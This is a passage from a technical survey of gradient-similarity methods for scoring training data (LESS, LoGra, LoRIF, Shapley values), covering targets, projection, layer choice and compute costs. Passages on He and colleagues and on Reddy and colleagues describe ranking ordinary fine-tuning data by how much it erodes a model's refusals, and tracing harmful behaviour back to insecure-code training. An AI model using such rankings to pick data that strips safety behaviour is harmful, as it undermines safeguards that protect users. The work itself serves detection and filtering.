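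Taking the maximum can mislead because the same score can mean different things for different subtasks, as Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*. They used Llama-3-8B and the LESS score to score a large set of reasoning examples against seven benchmarks. The average score was much higher for MMLU than for BBH, although the training data had less in common with MMLU. As a result, MMLU was the best match for more of the selected examples than any other benchmark, yet the trained model often did worse on MMLU than a model trained on a random selection.

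Target answer length seems to be part of the cause. For six of the seven benchmarks, the average score fell as the average answer length rose, with a correlation of −0.77. The exception was IFEval, which tests following detailed instructions. Seven benchmarks is a small sample, and they differ in much more than answer length. Across individual target examples, the correlation was only −0.08. Dai and colleagues suspect that averaging token gradients biases the direction of the result as well as its magnitude, and normalising the magnitude can't correct the direction. The noise model of Xia and colleagues doesn't explain the pattern, because if noise simply averaged out, longer answers would have less noisy gradients and, other things being equal, larger cosines.

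Dai and colleagues correct the scale by standardising the scores for each target example. They subtract the mean score over all candidates and divide by the standard deviation, so that a high value means a high score for that particular target. The table compares ways of combining the targets, by the average result over the seven benchmarks after training on 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the data:

| Selection rule | 5% | 10% | 15% |
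|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| Mean within each benchmark, then maximum (LESS) | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Sum over all target examples | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| Maximum over single target examples | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| The same maximum, after standardising | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |

Standardising helped at every size, and it helped again when Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B. For Llama-3-8B, the gains were below one point, and at 15 per cent the standardised rule only matched random selection. Their full method does slightly better because it also considers which targets the already selected texts cover. Standardising is a useful precaution for a target set that mixes several skills, and it takes little computation. With only one target example, it doesn't change the order of the candidates.

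Clustering a very large target set is a compromise between averaging all the targets and comparing each candidate with every one. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) clustered 43,469 unsafe responses, which were the targets for a safety filter, and compared each candidate with the cluster centres. This keeps different kinds of unsafe response apart.

### Reference answers and sampled answers

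LESS takes its target outputs from the benchmarks, whose answers people wrote or checked. This suits data selection, where the aim is to make the model more likely to produce a known good answer. Xia and colleagues point out that the derivation works for any differentiable measure, not only a text's loss, so the target could also be an estimate of how toxic an output is.

To explain a model's behaviour, the target should be the output that the model actually produced. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 questions that their model answered wrongly and searched for the passages that most favoured each wrong answer. In 28.5 per cent of cases, at least one retrieved passage supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor" where the reference answer was "comedian". More often, the passages matched only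 part of the question, which suggests that the model had guessed from names or common associations. Using the reference answers as targets would have retrieved passages that favour "comedian", which would not explain why the model answered "actor".

If the target is a general tendency rather than a single output, one can sample many outputs and keep those that show it. Reddy and colleagues studied models that had learned to write insecure code and then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They asked each model such questions and kept the responses that another language model, Claude 5 Opus, judged clearly harmful. Each training example's score was its mean similarity to these responses. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 87 per cent of the time for a Mistral model, compared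 with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Filtering also matters because the gradients of unfiltered samples cancel on average. Suppose a model outputs yes with probability 0.2 and no with probability 0.8, and one weight sets the log-odds of yes. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −0.8 for yes and +0.2 for no, so the average slope over many samples is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The same cancellation occurs for any model and prompt, which leaves an average gradient that is mostly noise. If one keeps only the samples that show a behaviour, their average gradient is the gradient of the negative log-probability of the behaviour as a whole, which is the natural target. This holds exactly only if one samples from the model's own probabilities, sums the loss over tokens, and averages before normalising. LESS-style averaging over tokens makes it approximate.

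The cancellation also depends on sampling outputs from the same model used to compute the gradients. Reddy and colleagues found that gradients from one model did not always carry over to responses written by another. A model's own outputs are therefore the safer target when explaining its behaviour.

### Contrasting two target sets

A target output has many properties besides the one of interest. A harmful answer to a question is also a fluent English text on a certain topic, and a candidate can score highly by matching any of this. He and colleagues deal with the problem by subtracting a second set of targets. They took ten harmful instructions about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and with a safe one, such as a refusal. The score is

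score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g(z) is the candidate's normalised gradient, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the two sets. This equals g(z) · (g_harm − g_safe), so whatever the two sets have in common drops out.

In an invented example, a model has two weights. The first affects only how well it predicts texts on the topic, and the second affects whether it complies. The harmful target has the gradient direction (0.8, 0.6) and the safe target has (0.8, −0.6). Against the harmful target, candidate C (1, 0) scores 0.8 and candidate D (0, 1) scores 0.6, so C ranks first although it has no effect on compliance. Subtracting each candidate's score against the safe target gives C a score of 0 and D a score of 1.2.

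He and colleagues ranked two datasets of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, with and without the safe set. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked or the 100 lowest-ranked examples and measured how often it fully answered harmful requests:

| Dataset | Target | Top 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful set only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful minus safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
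| Dolly | Harmful set only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful minus safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

For comparison, 100 random examples gave 13.0 per cent for Alpaca and 8.2 per cent for Dolly. With the harmful set alone, the ranking was uninformative for Alpaca and reversed for Dolly. With the contrast, the top-ranked examples did far more damage than the bottom-ranked ones in both datasets. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 17 points, but the differences between top and bottom were larger. The lowest-ranked Dolly examples were still no safer than a random selection, so a low score does not show that an example is safe.

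A contrast between two sets of outputs suits questions about one property, such as whether the model refuses, flatters the user or answers in a certain tone. The two sets should use the same prompts and differ as little as possible apart from that property, because the subtraction will leave any other differences in the target. A broad skill like answering exam questions often has no natural opposite, so a single set of good answers is simpler.

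### Which tokens to include

Instruction tuning usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, and the candidate's gradient should leave it out too if the score is to describe the step that training would take. In the LESS pool, examples from FLAN V2, a collection of converted language datasets, average 356 prompt tokens and 31 completion tokens. If the prompts were included, they would make up about 92 per cent of the tokens in an average example, and the score would mostly measure how the example teaches the model to predict prompts. Kachler and colleagues mask the prompt for both candidates and targets because they consider gradients from the response alone more informative.

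In pre-training, however, the model learns to predict every token of a passage, so Chang and colleagues include all tokens of a training passage. For a target, they include only the answer tokens. In general, the candidate's loss should match the loss used in training, and the target's loss should cover only the output one wants to explain or improve.

The same principle applies to the choice between summing and averaging token gradients. If a training program averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, without first averaging within each example, a long completion contributes more to the step than a short one. Its contribution is then proportional to the sum of its token gradients, and a dot-product score should use that sum. The cosine is the same for the sum and the average, but both can hide the effects of individual tokens. Suppose a completion has two tokens with gradients (1,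 0) and (−1, 0.2), and the target gradient is (1, 0). The average, (0, 0.1), has a cosine of 0 with the target, although the first token alone would score 1. Xia and colleagues regard the length bias as a sign that one should select individual tokens, because some tokens in a text help with the target and others do not. They did not do this because computing a separate gradient for every token takes too much computation. The problem grows with length, because averaging over a long document can hide a few relevant sentences.

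He and colleagues take a step in this direction that needs little computation, using only the first ten tokens of each response. They found that gradients from these tokens were more informative than gradients from whole responses, as the opening words usually show whether a model is refusing or complying. Reddy and colleagues, who also study safety, use the full text. In a test on mathematics problems, they found that using fewer tokens saved time, but they judged it risky because it was unlikely to work for longer documents. Their safety filter reduced harmful answers more than that of He and colleagues, but the two filters also differ in several other ways.

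The first few tokens are a reasonable target when the behaviour shows at the start of the response, as a refusal does. They are a poor target for a response that opens politely and turns harmful later, or for a mathematical solution, where the first ten tokens may only restate the problem and the decisive step comes near the end.

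## Computing and storing the gradients

Xia and colleagues compute the LESS scores in five steps:

1. **Warm-up run.** Train with LoRA on a random 5 per cent of the pool to obtain four checkpoints and their Adam moment estimates.
2. **Gradients.** At each of the four checkpoints, compute the gradient of every candidate's loss and convert it into an Adam update.
3. **Compression.** Multiply each update by a random matrix, which shrinks it from 135 million numbers to 8,192.
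4. **Storage.** Save the compressed updates to disk as a gradient datastore.
5. **Lookup.** For a new target set, compute the target gradients at the same checkpoints, compress them with the same matrix, and take their cosines with the stored vectors.

Steps 1 to 4 don't involve the target, so the same datastore can be used for any number of target sets. The nine TydiQA examples require only 36 new gradients, and the 285 MMLU examples require 1,140. Comparing these gradients with the whole datastore takes less than a minute.

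Step 2 takes most of the compute. It requires a gradient for each of the 270,679 candidates at each of four checkpoints, or 1,082,716 gradients in total. Computing them took 48 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, at about six gradients a second. This is four passes through the pool, whereas the warm-up run, with four epochs on a twentieth of the data, is a fifth of a pass. Ordinary training does not supply these individual gradients because it uses only their average over each batch.

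### LoRA gradients and random projection

At two bytes per number, the datastore takes up 270,679 × 4 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 17.7 GB. Without compression it would be far larger:

| Stored vector | Numbers per gradient | Size of datastore |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 6.9 billion | 15,000 TB |
| LoRA gradient | 135 million | 292 TB |
| Projected LoRA gradient | 8,192 | 0.0177 TB |

Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks. Each block contains attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices, which process each token separately. Xia and colleagues add LoRA matrices only to the attention part. Each attention matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, and the two LoRA matrices added to it (4,096 × 128 and 128 × 4,096) together hold about a million weights. With four attention matrices in each of the 32 blocks, the total is roughly 135 million LoRA weights.

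A score computed from LoRA gradients leaves out every weight outside the added matrices. This does no harm if the final training run uses the same LoRA setup, but a run that trains all the weights also changes the MLP matrices, which the score does not cover. LoRA also reduces computing time less than storage, because the gradient calculation still has to pass through all the frozen weights.

Random projection then compresses the LoRA gradient from 135 million entries to 8,192 numbers. Each number is the sum of all the entries, with a random plus or minus sign in front of each entry. The signs are the same for every text. This preserves dot products on average. For example, the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a dot product of 24. With the signs (+, +) they become 7 and 7, whose product is 49. With (+, −) they become 1 and −1, whose product is −1. The other two sign patterns give the same two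 products, so the average is 24.

With 135 million entries, one can try only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, so the average is approximate. For two nearly perpendicular unit vectors, the typical error is about 1/√d, where d is the number of patterns tried, which gives 0.011 for 8,192 patterns and 0.031 for 1,024. Candidates whose true cosines differ by less than this error can easily swap places in the ranking.

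The Adam update has to come before the projection, because Adam rescales each entry separately and the projection mixes the entries together.

### Warm-up size, checkpoints and projection size

Xia and colleagues varied these settings and trained Llama-2-7B on the top 5 per cent of the pool each time. The results are averages over MMLU, TydiQA and BBH:

| Warm-up data | Checkpoints | Numbers per gradient | Result | Datastore |
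|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | – | 46.0 | – |
| 5% (usual setting) | 4 | 8,192 | 49.3 | 17.7 GB |
| 25% | 4 | 8,192 | 49.9 | 17.7 GB |
| 100% | 4 | 8,192 | 50.5 | 17.7 GB |
| 5% | 1 | 8,192 | 47.8 | 4.4 GB |
| 100%, separate experiment | 4 | 1,024 | 48.4 | 2.2 GB |
| 100%, separate experiment | 4 | 2,048 | 48.8 | 4.4 GB |
| 100%, separate experiment | 4 | 4,096 | 49.2 | 8.9 GB |
| 100%, separate experiment | 4 | 8,192 | 49.7 | 17.7 GB |

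The same configuration, with a full warm-up and 8,192 numbers, scored 50.5 in one experiment and 49.7 in the other. The projection experiment used a single random seed, so the steps of about half a point between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance. The overall rise from 1,024 to 8,192 numbers is more convincing, though it comes mainly from BBH (2.0 points) and TydiQA (1.3 points). MMLU rose by only 0.4.

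Using a single checkpoint cuts the gradient computation to a quarter, or about 12 hours, and keeps slightly more than half of the gain over random selection. A smaller projection saves disk space but doesn't reduce the number of gradients to compute. Warming up on the whole pool gives the best result, but it requires four epochs of training on all the data, which data selection may have been meant to avoid.

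### Reusing gradients from an earlier checkpoint

Gradients often change slowly enough that one can reuse some of them at the next checkpoint. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, saved the candidates' gradients after 80 steps of a warm-up run and compared them with target gradients from step 120. Across two models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B) and several pools and targets, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with the ranking from fully recomputed gradients. The top of the ranking was less stable, and the old gradients missed 10 to 22 per cent of the 1,000 candidates that full recomputation selected from a pool of 10,000.

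Su and colleagues therefore recompute gradients only for the candidates that score highest with the old ones, because low-scoring candidates are unlikely to be selected after an update. Recomputing the top 30 per cent selected the same 1,000 candidates as full recomputation in every setting and made the gradient stage about 3.5 times faster. The recomputed share must be larger than the selected share to allow for changes in the scores. Over four checkpoints, the method needs one full set of gradients and three partial ones, or an average of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 gradients per candidate instead of 4. The resulting selection overlapped with that of full recomputation by at least 98 per cent.

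At that rate, the LESS computation would take about 23 hours instead of 48. But the LESS checkpoints are about 106 steps apart, and the first comes early in training, a stage at which Su and colleagues found old gradients less reliable. Every recomputed candidate has both an old and a new score, so a simple check is to compare them. If they disagree, that is a reason to recompute more.

Su and colleagues also trained models on the selected texts, this time with quotas for source and length. Under these quotas, partial recomputation does not always select the same texts as full recomputation, and the models trained on its selections scored 4.3 points lower on GSM8K. That difference is about one standard deviation between training runs, so it may be due to chance.

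### Compressing each layer separately

LESS computes the whole LoRA gradient before compressing it. The same approach is impractical for the full gradient of a large model. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculate that compressing the gradient of a model with 8 billion weights to about 4,000 numbers would require a random matrix of 128 TB. Their method, LoGra, needs about 1 GB.

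LoGra makes use of the way a weight matrix gets its gradient. For each token t, the layer receives an input vector aₜ. The backward pass then produces a vector gₜ, which contains the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient of the weight matrix is the sum of gₜaₜᵀ over all tokens, where gₜaₜᵀ is the table of every entry of gₜ times every entry of aₜ. LoGra shrinks the two vectors with small random matrices, P and Q, before multiplying them:

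Σₜ (P gₜ)(Q aₜ)ᵀ = P (Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ) Qᵀ

The right-hand side is the compressed gradient, and the left-hand side gives the same result without computing the full gradient. To compress the gradient of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, an ordinary random projection would need about 69 billion random entries, while P and Q together have 524,288.

Choe and colleagues applied LoGra to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. One A100 processed 4,696 tokens a second, so the whole set would take about 59 hours. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 TB, several hundred times the size of the text, and disk space limited the size of the dataset more than computing time did. Storing the gradients is still worthwhile for repeated use, because at the prices Choe and colleagues quote, keeping them for a month costs about $76 and recomputing them once costs about $236.

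Choe and colleagues designed LoGra for influence functions, but its compressed gradients also work for plain dot products and cosines. Unlike LESS, LoGra covers pre-training as well as fine-tuning. However, one cannot apply the Adam update to the compressed gradients, because it needs the individual entries of the full gradient.

It is also possible to keep the vectors aₜ and gₜ without compressing them. The dot product of two gradients for a layer is then

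Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(gₜ · g′ₛ)

where t runs over the tokens of one text and s over those of the other. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the vectors take less space than the gradient if the text has fewer than 2,048 tokens. But the sum covers every pair of tokens, so for long texts it is faster to compute the gradients themselves.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that estimates the computing resources both routes need for each layer and operation, then uses the route that needs fewer. Both routes are exact, so the choice does not affect the scores. In tests on Qwen models, the library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it could handle a model with 110 billion weights on four H200 GPUs. It has built-in versions of TracIn and LESS and can record gradients during an existing training run. The speed tests used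 only 512 training passages, so they provide little evidence about storing and reading the gradients of a large pool.

### Storing two vectors instead of a matrix

Reading the stored gradients takes most of the lookup time once the datastore is large. In *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), comparing 1,000 targets with 233,000 training examples using LoGra took 211 seconds, 96 per cent of which was spent loading gradients.

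LoGra stores a small matrix for each layer and text. LoRIF replaces it with the closest matrix of the form uvᵀ and stores only the vectors u and v. For a 32 × 32 matrix, that is 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The dot product of two such matrices is (u · u′)(v · v′), which can be computed without rebuilding them. In the lookup test, this change alone reduced the time from 211 seconds to 11. Li and colleagues reduced it to 7 by also compressing the curvature correction, which gradient-similarity scores don't use.

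The approximation would be exact if only one token contributed to a layer's gradient, because gaᵀ already has the form uvᵀ. In practice the gradient is a sum over many tokens, usually including those of the prompt, and uvᵀ keeps only the strongest part of that sum. Storing several pairs of vectors reduces this loss, but Li and colleagues found that quadrupling the number of entries in the matrix improved agreement with retraining more than storing four times as many pairs. It also takes less space, because it only doubles the combined length of u and v. LoRIF needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGra at similar quality. Li and colleagues used it on a 70-billion-weight model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. A LESS datastore of 17.7 GB fits in the memory of one large GPU, so LoRIF's faster reading matters mainly for much bigger collections.

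### Stopping after the last four blocks

SimpleLoRIF, the version of LoRIF that Reddy and colleagues built for their safety filter, drops the curvature correction and uses gradients from only the model's last four blocks. Computing a full gradient takes a forward pass through all the blocks and then a backward pass from the last to the first. The backward pass normally takes about twice as long as the forward pass, but SimpleLoRIF can stop it after four blocks.

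Reddy and colleagues used a test on mathematics problems to choose the number of blocks. They scored each test problem by its highest cosine with any training problem, and checked whether this predicted which problems the model would newly solve after training. With four blocks, a newly solved problem had the higher score in 68 per cent of comparisons with other problems, where chance would give 50 per cent. Two blocks gave 65 per cent, and six or eight were hardly better than four, so the prediction was fairly weak at best. They report a speedup of 91.53 per cent, which probably means that the method was almost twice as fast. A reduction in time of that size is unlikely, because skipping the entire backward pass would save only about two-thirds of the time at the same batch size.

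In October 2026 Reddy and colleagues reported processing 939,343 examples in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. This looks much faster than LESS, but the two jobs differ in almost every respect:

| | LESS | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Gradients per example | 4 | 1 |
| Weights included | LoRA matrices in all blocks | Last four blocks |
| GPU time | 48 hours (A100) | About 8 hours (H100) |
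| Gradients per second per GPU | 6 | 32 |

The H100 is faster than the A100, and the scoring model has less than a tenth as many weights. Those two differences alone could account for a fivefold higher rate. The texts in the two pools also differ in length. A fair comparison would use the same model, texts and hardware for both methods, and would also measure the quality of their rankings.

### Which layers to use

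Gradients for the last four blocks take the least compute, because gradients for any earlier block require a longer backward pass. Researchers disagree about whether the last four blocks are also the most informative.

In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly and colleagues argue against the common practice of using only the last layer, because training examples often push the same weight in opposite directions. If half of them push it up and the other half push it down equally hard, the weight barely moves, but each example's large gradient for that weight still enters the dot product. They measure this cancellation by dividing the total length of all the examples' gradients by the distance the weights moved.

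In a small news classifier, this ratio was 2,966 for the last layer and 1,863 for the first. Yeh and colleagues removed the strongest proponents of each test example and retrained. With scores from the first layer, the probability of the correct class fell by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.016 for the last layer and 0.065 for all layers together. In larger classifiers, they used the word-embedding layer, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Two texts can have a non-zero dot product there only if they share a token, but all texts share the start and end markers. On three classification tasks, scores from this layer did 4 to 10 times better in the deletion test than methods that use the last layer. Yeh and colleagues warn that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

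Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found no such rule in a test on four language models. They added wrong labels to eight classification datasets, scored the examples using different groups of layers, removed the lowest-scoring 30 per cent and retrained. The embedding layer had the least cancellation, but a layer's cancellation had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. The best layers were in the first half of Mistral-7B, around the middle of Qwen-2.5 1.5B and towards the end of RoBERTa-Large. For Llama-3.2 1B, no group of layers beat removing examples at random.

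The ranking of layers also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores across validation examples. For Mistral-7B, TracIn scores from the output layer ranked twelfth among the configurations when averaged, but first when each validation example voted for the training examples to remove.

In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared using the gradients of selected layers with randomly projecting the full gradient. They paraphrased 988 instruction examples and tested whether the gradient of each paraphrase was closest to that of its original among five similar texts. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, the full gradient picked the original 99.3 per cent of the time. When they replaced the paraphrased answers with new ones written by the model, accuracy dropped to 21.8 per cent, where chance is 20 per cent. A search over the model's 113 weight matrices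 found small subsets that reached 99.8 per cent on the paraphrases and about 36 per cent on the new answers. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's cosines almost perfectly, and therefore also its mistakes.

This suggests that some matrices add mostly noise, but it doesn't show which ones to use. Hinterleitner and colleagues chose the subsets by their accuracy on the retrieval task itself, and recognising a paraphrase is only a minimum requirement for an influence score. On the new answers, early and late layers did best and middle layers worst, unlike in Qwen and Mistral.

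The reported times, about 4 hours for choosing layers and more than 900 for projection, also overstate the advantage of choosing layers. The projections kept 1 to 5 per cent of the gradient, which is at least 12 million numbers, whereas LESS keeps 8,192. Choosing layers that make up 5 per cent of the model still leaves 60 million numbers per text, so a reusable datastore would need projection as well.

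Choe and colleagues cite earlier findings that a subset of layers cannot capture an example's full influence. The evidence does not support a general rule about layer depth, so anyone who drops layers to save time should first check the effect on a sample of their own data.

### Scoring with a smaller model

The scoring model can differ from the model being trained. Xia and colleagues used the Llama-2-7B datastore to select data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Llama-2-13B averaged 54.0 over the three benchmarks with this data, 53.1 with data selected using its own gradients, and 51.1 with random data. Mistral-7B averaged about 59.4 with data selected using either Llama-2-7B's gradients or its own, and 57.1 with random data.

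They also tried much smaller models from the Pythia family, with TydiQA as the target. Each column shows the results with data selected in a different way:

| Model trained | Random | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.8 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 |
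| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 |

Pythia-14M scored zero on TydiQA, but the data it selected was at least as good as random data for every larger Pythia model. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that very small models can select data effectively. Pythia-1B was clearly better at selecting data, and the evidence for the 14M model is thin because each result comes from a single run and three of its four gains are below one point.

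None of the Pythia selections gave Llama-2-7B a clear advantage over random data, and the Pythia-14M selection lowered its score by four points. In theory, a selection carries over if the dot products between examples are roughly the same in both models. Xia and colleagues suggest that this is hard to predict when the models differ greatly in ability. Selections can carry over between model families. Data selected with Llama-2-7B worked well for Mistral-7B, and the safety scores that Reddy and colleagues computed with Qwen3-0.6B also worked for Llama and Olmo models.

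### Predicting the scores from the text

Kachler and colleagues use gradients only to train Influcoder, an encoder (a small model that turns a text into a vector). They compute gradient cosines for a sample of candidates and targets, and train the encoder until the cosines between its vectors give a similar ranking. These cosines then predict the scores, so scoring a new candidate takes one pass through the encoder and no gradient. Their encoder has 68 million weights and stores 512 numbers per text.

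When trained to imitate Qwen3-4B, Influcoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra on that model and 18 times as fast as LoGra on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. These figures exclude computing the sample gradients and training the encoder. With those steps included, Influcoder becomes faster overall than LESS on Qwen3-1.7B after about 7,100 texts, and faster than LoGra on the same model after about 25,000.

Influcoder is somewhat less accurate than LESS. In one test, both methods ranked a pool of 10,000 chat texts to find 66 toxic examples. On a scale where 1 means that all the toxic examples come first, Influcoder scored 0.646 and LESS 0.659. Influcoder took about 6 minutes, including its training, and LESS took 80. On a second version of the pool, Influcoder scored 0.714 and LESS 0.758. In a test of finding the training texts that state a given fact, Influcoder's top 50 results included 46 per cent of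 those texts, compared with 50 per cent for LESS.

Influcoder's accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text missing from its training sample. A LESS datastore needs only a few new gradients for an unfamiliar target set, but Influcoder may need a new sample of gradients and another round of training. Kachler and colleagues therefore recommend LESS or LoGra for data from arbitrary sources.

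## Why gradient scores cost less than retraining and Shapley values

Computing gradient scores for a whole pool at four checkpoints takes about as much compute as one four-epoch training run on the pool. Methods that measure influence by retraining need many full training runs, and for most of these methods the number of runs grows with the number of examples.

### Methods that retrain the model

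Measuring the leave-one-out effects of n examples requires training n + 1 models: one on all the data and n that each omit one example. If the models are saved, measuring the effects on a new target takes only forward passes. Results vary by chance between runs, and averaging out this variation takes additional runs. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of runs per example grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

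Each training run on a random subset of the data provides some information about every example, whereas a leave-one-out run provides information about only one. Feldman and Zhang used random subsets in a method that Hammoudeh and Lowd call Downsampling. They trained models on random 70 per cent subsets and compared the average target loss of models trained with an example to that of models trained without it. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, they trained 4,000 models.

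Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted a linear regression to the results of such runs. It predicts a model's output on one target from the list of examples in its training subset S:

output(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

The coefficient wᵢ is the influence score of example i. Fitting 50,000 coefficients takes many training runs, because each run provides only one data point for the regression. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the dataset and 1.5 million on random tenths. A run on half the data took 17 seconds on an A100, so the 300,000 runs took about 59 GPU-days. If each run took an hour, they would take 34 GPU-years. However, the same models were used for 60,000 targets, because a new target needs only forward passes and a new regression.

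Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley value to training data. If v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the subset S, the value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every subset S that excludes example i. There are C(n − 1, |S|) such subsets of size |S|, so dividing by this number gives every size equal weight. Calculating the sum exactly requires evaluating v on all 2ⁿ subsets of the data.

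Ghorbani and Zou estimate Shapley values by sampling. They put the examples in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the change in performance. Once performance is close to that of the full dataset, they count the remaining contributions as zero and start a new order. Hammoudeh and Lowd say the number of orders is usually about n, the number of examples, so the method takes about n² training runs if no order is cut short.

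*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a bound on how many random orders are enough to estimate an example's Shapley value. If the example's contributions span a range of 1, 738 orders are enough to estimate its value to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability. Each order takes two training runs for that example, one before adding it and one after. In a pool of 270,679 texts with a total value of 1, the average text is worth 0.0000037, so an estimate that could be off by 0.05 would be useless.

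Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a shortcut by Jia and colleagues, who replace the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Computing exact Shapley values for this classifier takes little more than sorting the training examples by distance from the target. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* objects that these values describe a different learning process, and that it is unclear how closely they match those of the original model.

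The costs are easiest to compare for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10:

| Method | Training runs for n examples | For 50,000 examples | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 50,001 | Effect of removing the example from the full dataset |
| Downsampling | Thousands | 4,000 | Average effect of removing it from random 70% subsets |
| Datamodels | Hundreds of thousands or more | 300,000 to 1,500,000 | Average effect of including it in random subsets of a chosen size |
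| Shapley value, sampled | About n² | 2.5 billion | Average effect of adding it to subsets of all sizes |
| Shapley value, exact | 2ⁿ | A number with 15,052 digits | The same |
| Gradient similarity, four checkpoints | About one four-epoch run | About one four-epoch run | Effect of training steps on the example |

### What separate scores miss

Suppose a dataset has three examples. Examples a and b are duplicates and together are worth 2, the same as either one alone. Example c always adds 1, so the whole dataset is worth 3.

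| Example | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Removing *a* changes nothing as long as *b* remains, so its leave-one-out effect is 0. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds over the six possible orders of adding the three examples. In three orders *a* comes before *b* and adds 2, and in the other three it comes after *b* and adds nothing, so the average is 1. Scoring each example separately gives both copies full credit, as gradient scores do at any one checkpoint.

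The sums measure how much credit is missing or counted twice, but they don't measure the mistakes that come from using the scores to choose data. Someone who selects the two examples with the highest separate scores gets a and b, which are worth 2 together, although a and c are worth 3. Someone who deletes every example with a leave-one-out effect of 0 loses both copies and 2 of the 3 points. Shapley values divide the total correctly, but all three are equal, so they don't show which pair to select either. No fixed scores could give the right sum for every subset, because a and b would each need a score of 2 and their scores would also have to add up to 2.

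The three methods disagree because they make different assumptions about which other data are present. If b is present with probability p, a adds 2(1 − p) on average. Separate scoring corresponds to p = 0 and leave-one-out to p = 1. A datamodel fitted to random halves of a large dataset would give each of two such duplicates a score of about 1. The score would be about 1.8 with random tenths and 0.5 with random three-quarters. The Shapley value averages over all values of p. A score from any of these methods is therefore incomplete unless the assumed amount of other data is reported with it.

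Ghorbani and Zou reject leave-one-out as unfair to data providers. They require that an example that never changes performance get no credit, that interchangeable examples get equal credit, and that an example's credits add up when two performance measures are added. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that leave-one-out also meets these three conditions. However, its scores don't necessarily add up to the value of the whole dataset. That property matters for dividing a payment among data owners, but much less for predicting the effect of deleting a text.

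Interactions between examples also change the effect of removing a group. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that removing a group of related examples usually has a larger effect than the sum of their separate leave-one-out effects. In the example above, removing a and b together has an effect of 2, while their separate effects add up to 0.

### When a Shapley value is a gradient dot product

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* avoids retraining by applying the Shapley value to individual training steps. The players are the examples in the batch, and the value of a subset S is the drop in target loss if the step used only the examples in S. Starting from the weights θₜ, such a step leads to

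θ(S) = θₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ), summed over the examples z in S

where ηₜ includes the division by the batch size. The first-order approximation used to derive TracIn turns the drop in target loss into a sum:

v(S) ≈ Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(target, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ), summed over the examples z in S

Each example now adds the same amount whichever other examples are already in S. The Shapley value averages this amount over all orders, so it is simply

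φ(z) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(target, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

Shapley values add across training steps, so an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values at each step that used it. This sum is the step-by-step TracIn score.

This result gives the dot-product score a second justification, but it does not solve the duplicate problem. The first-order approximation removes all interactions between examples within a step, so the Shapley value, leave-one-out and scoring each example separately would all give the same answer for that step.

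The second-order version keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion:

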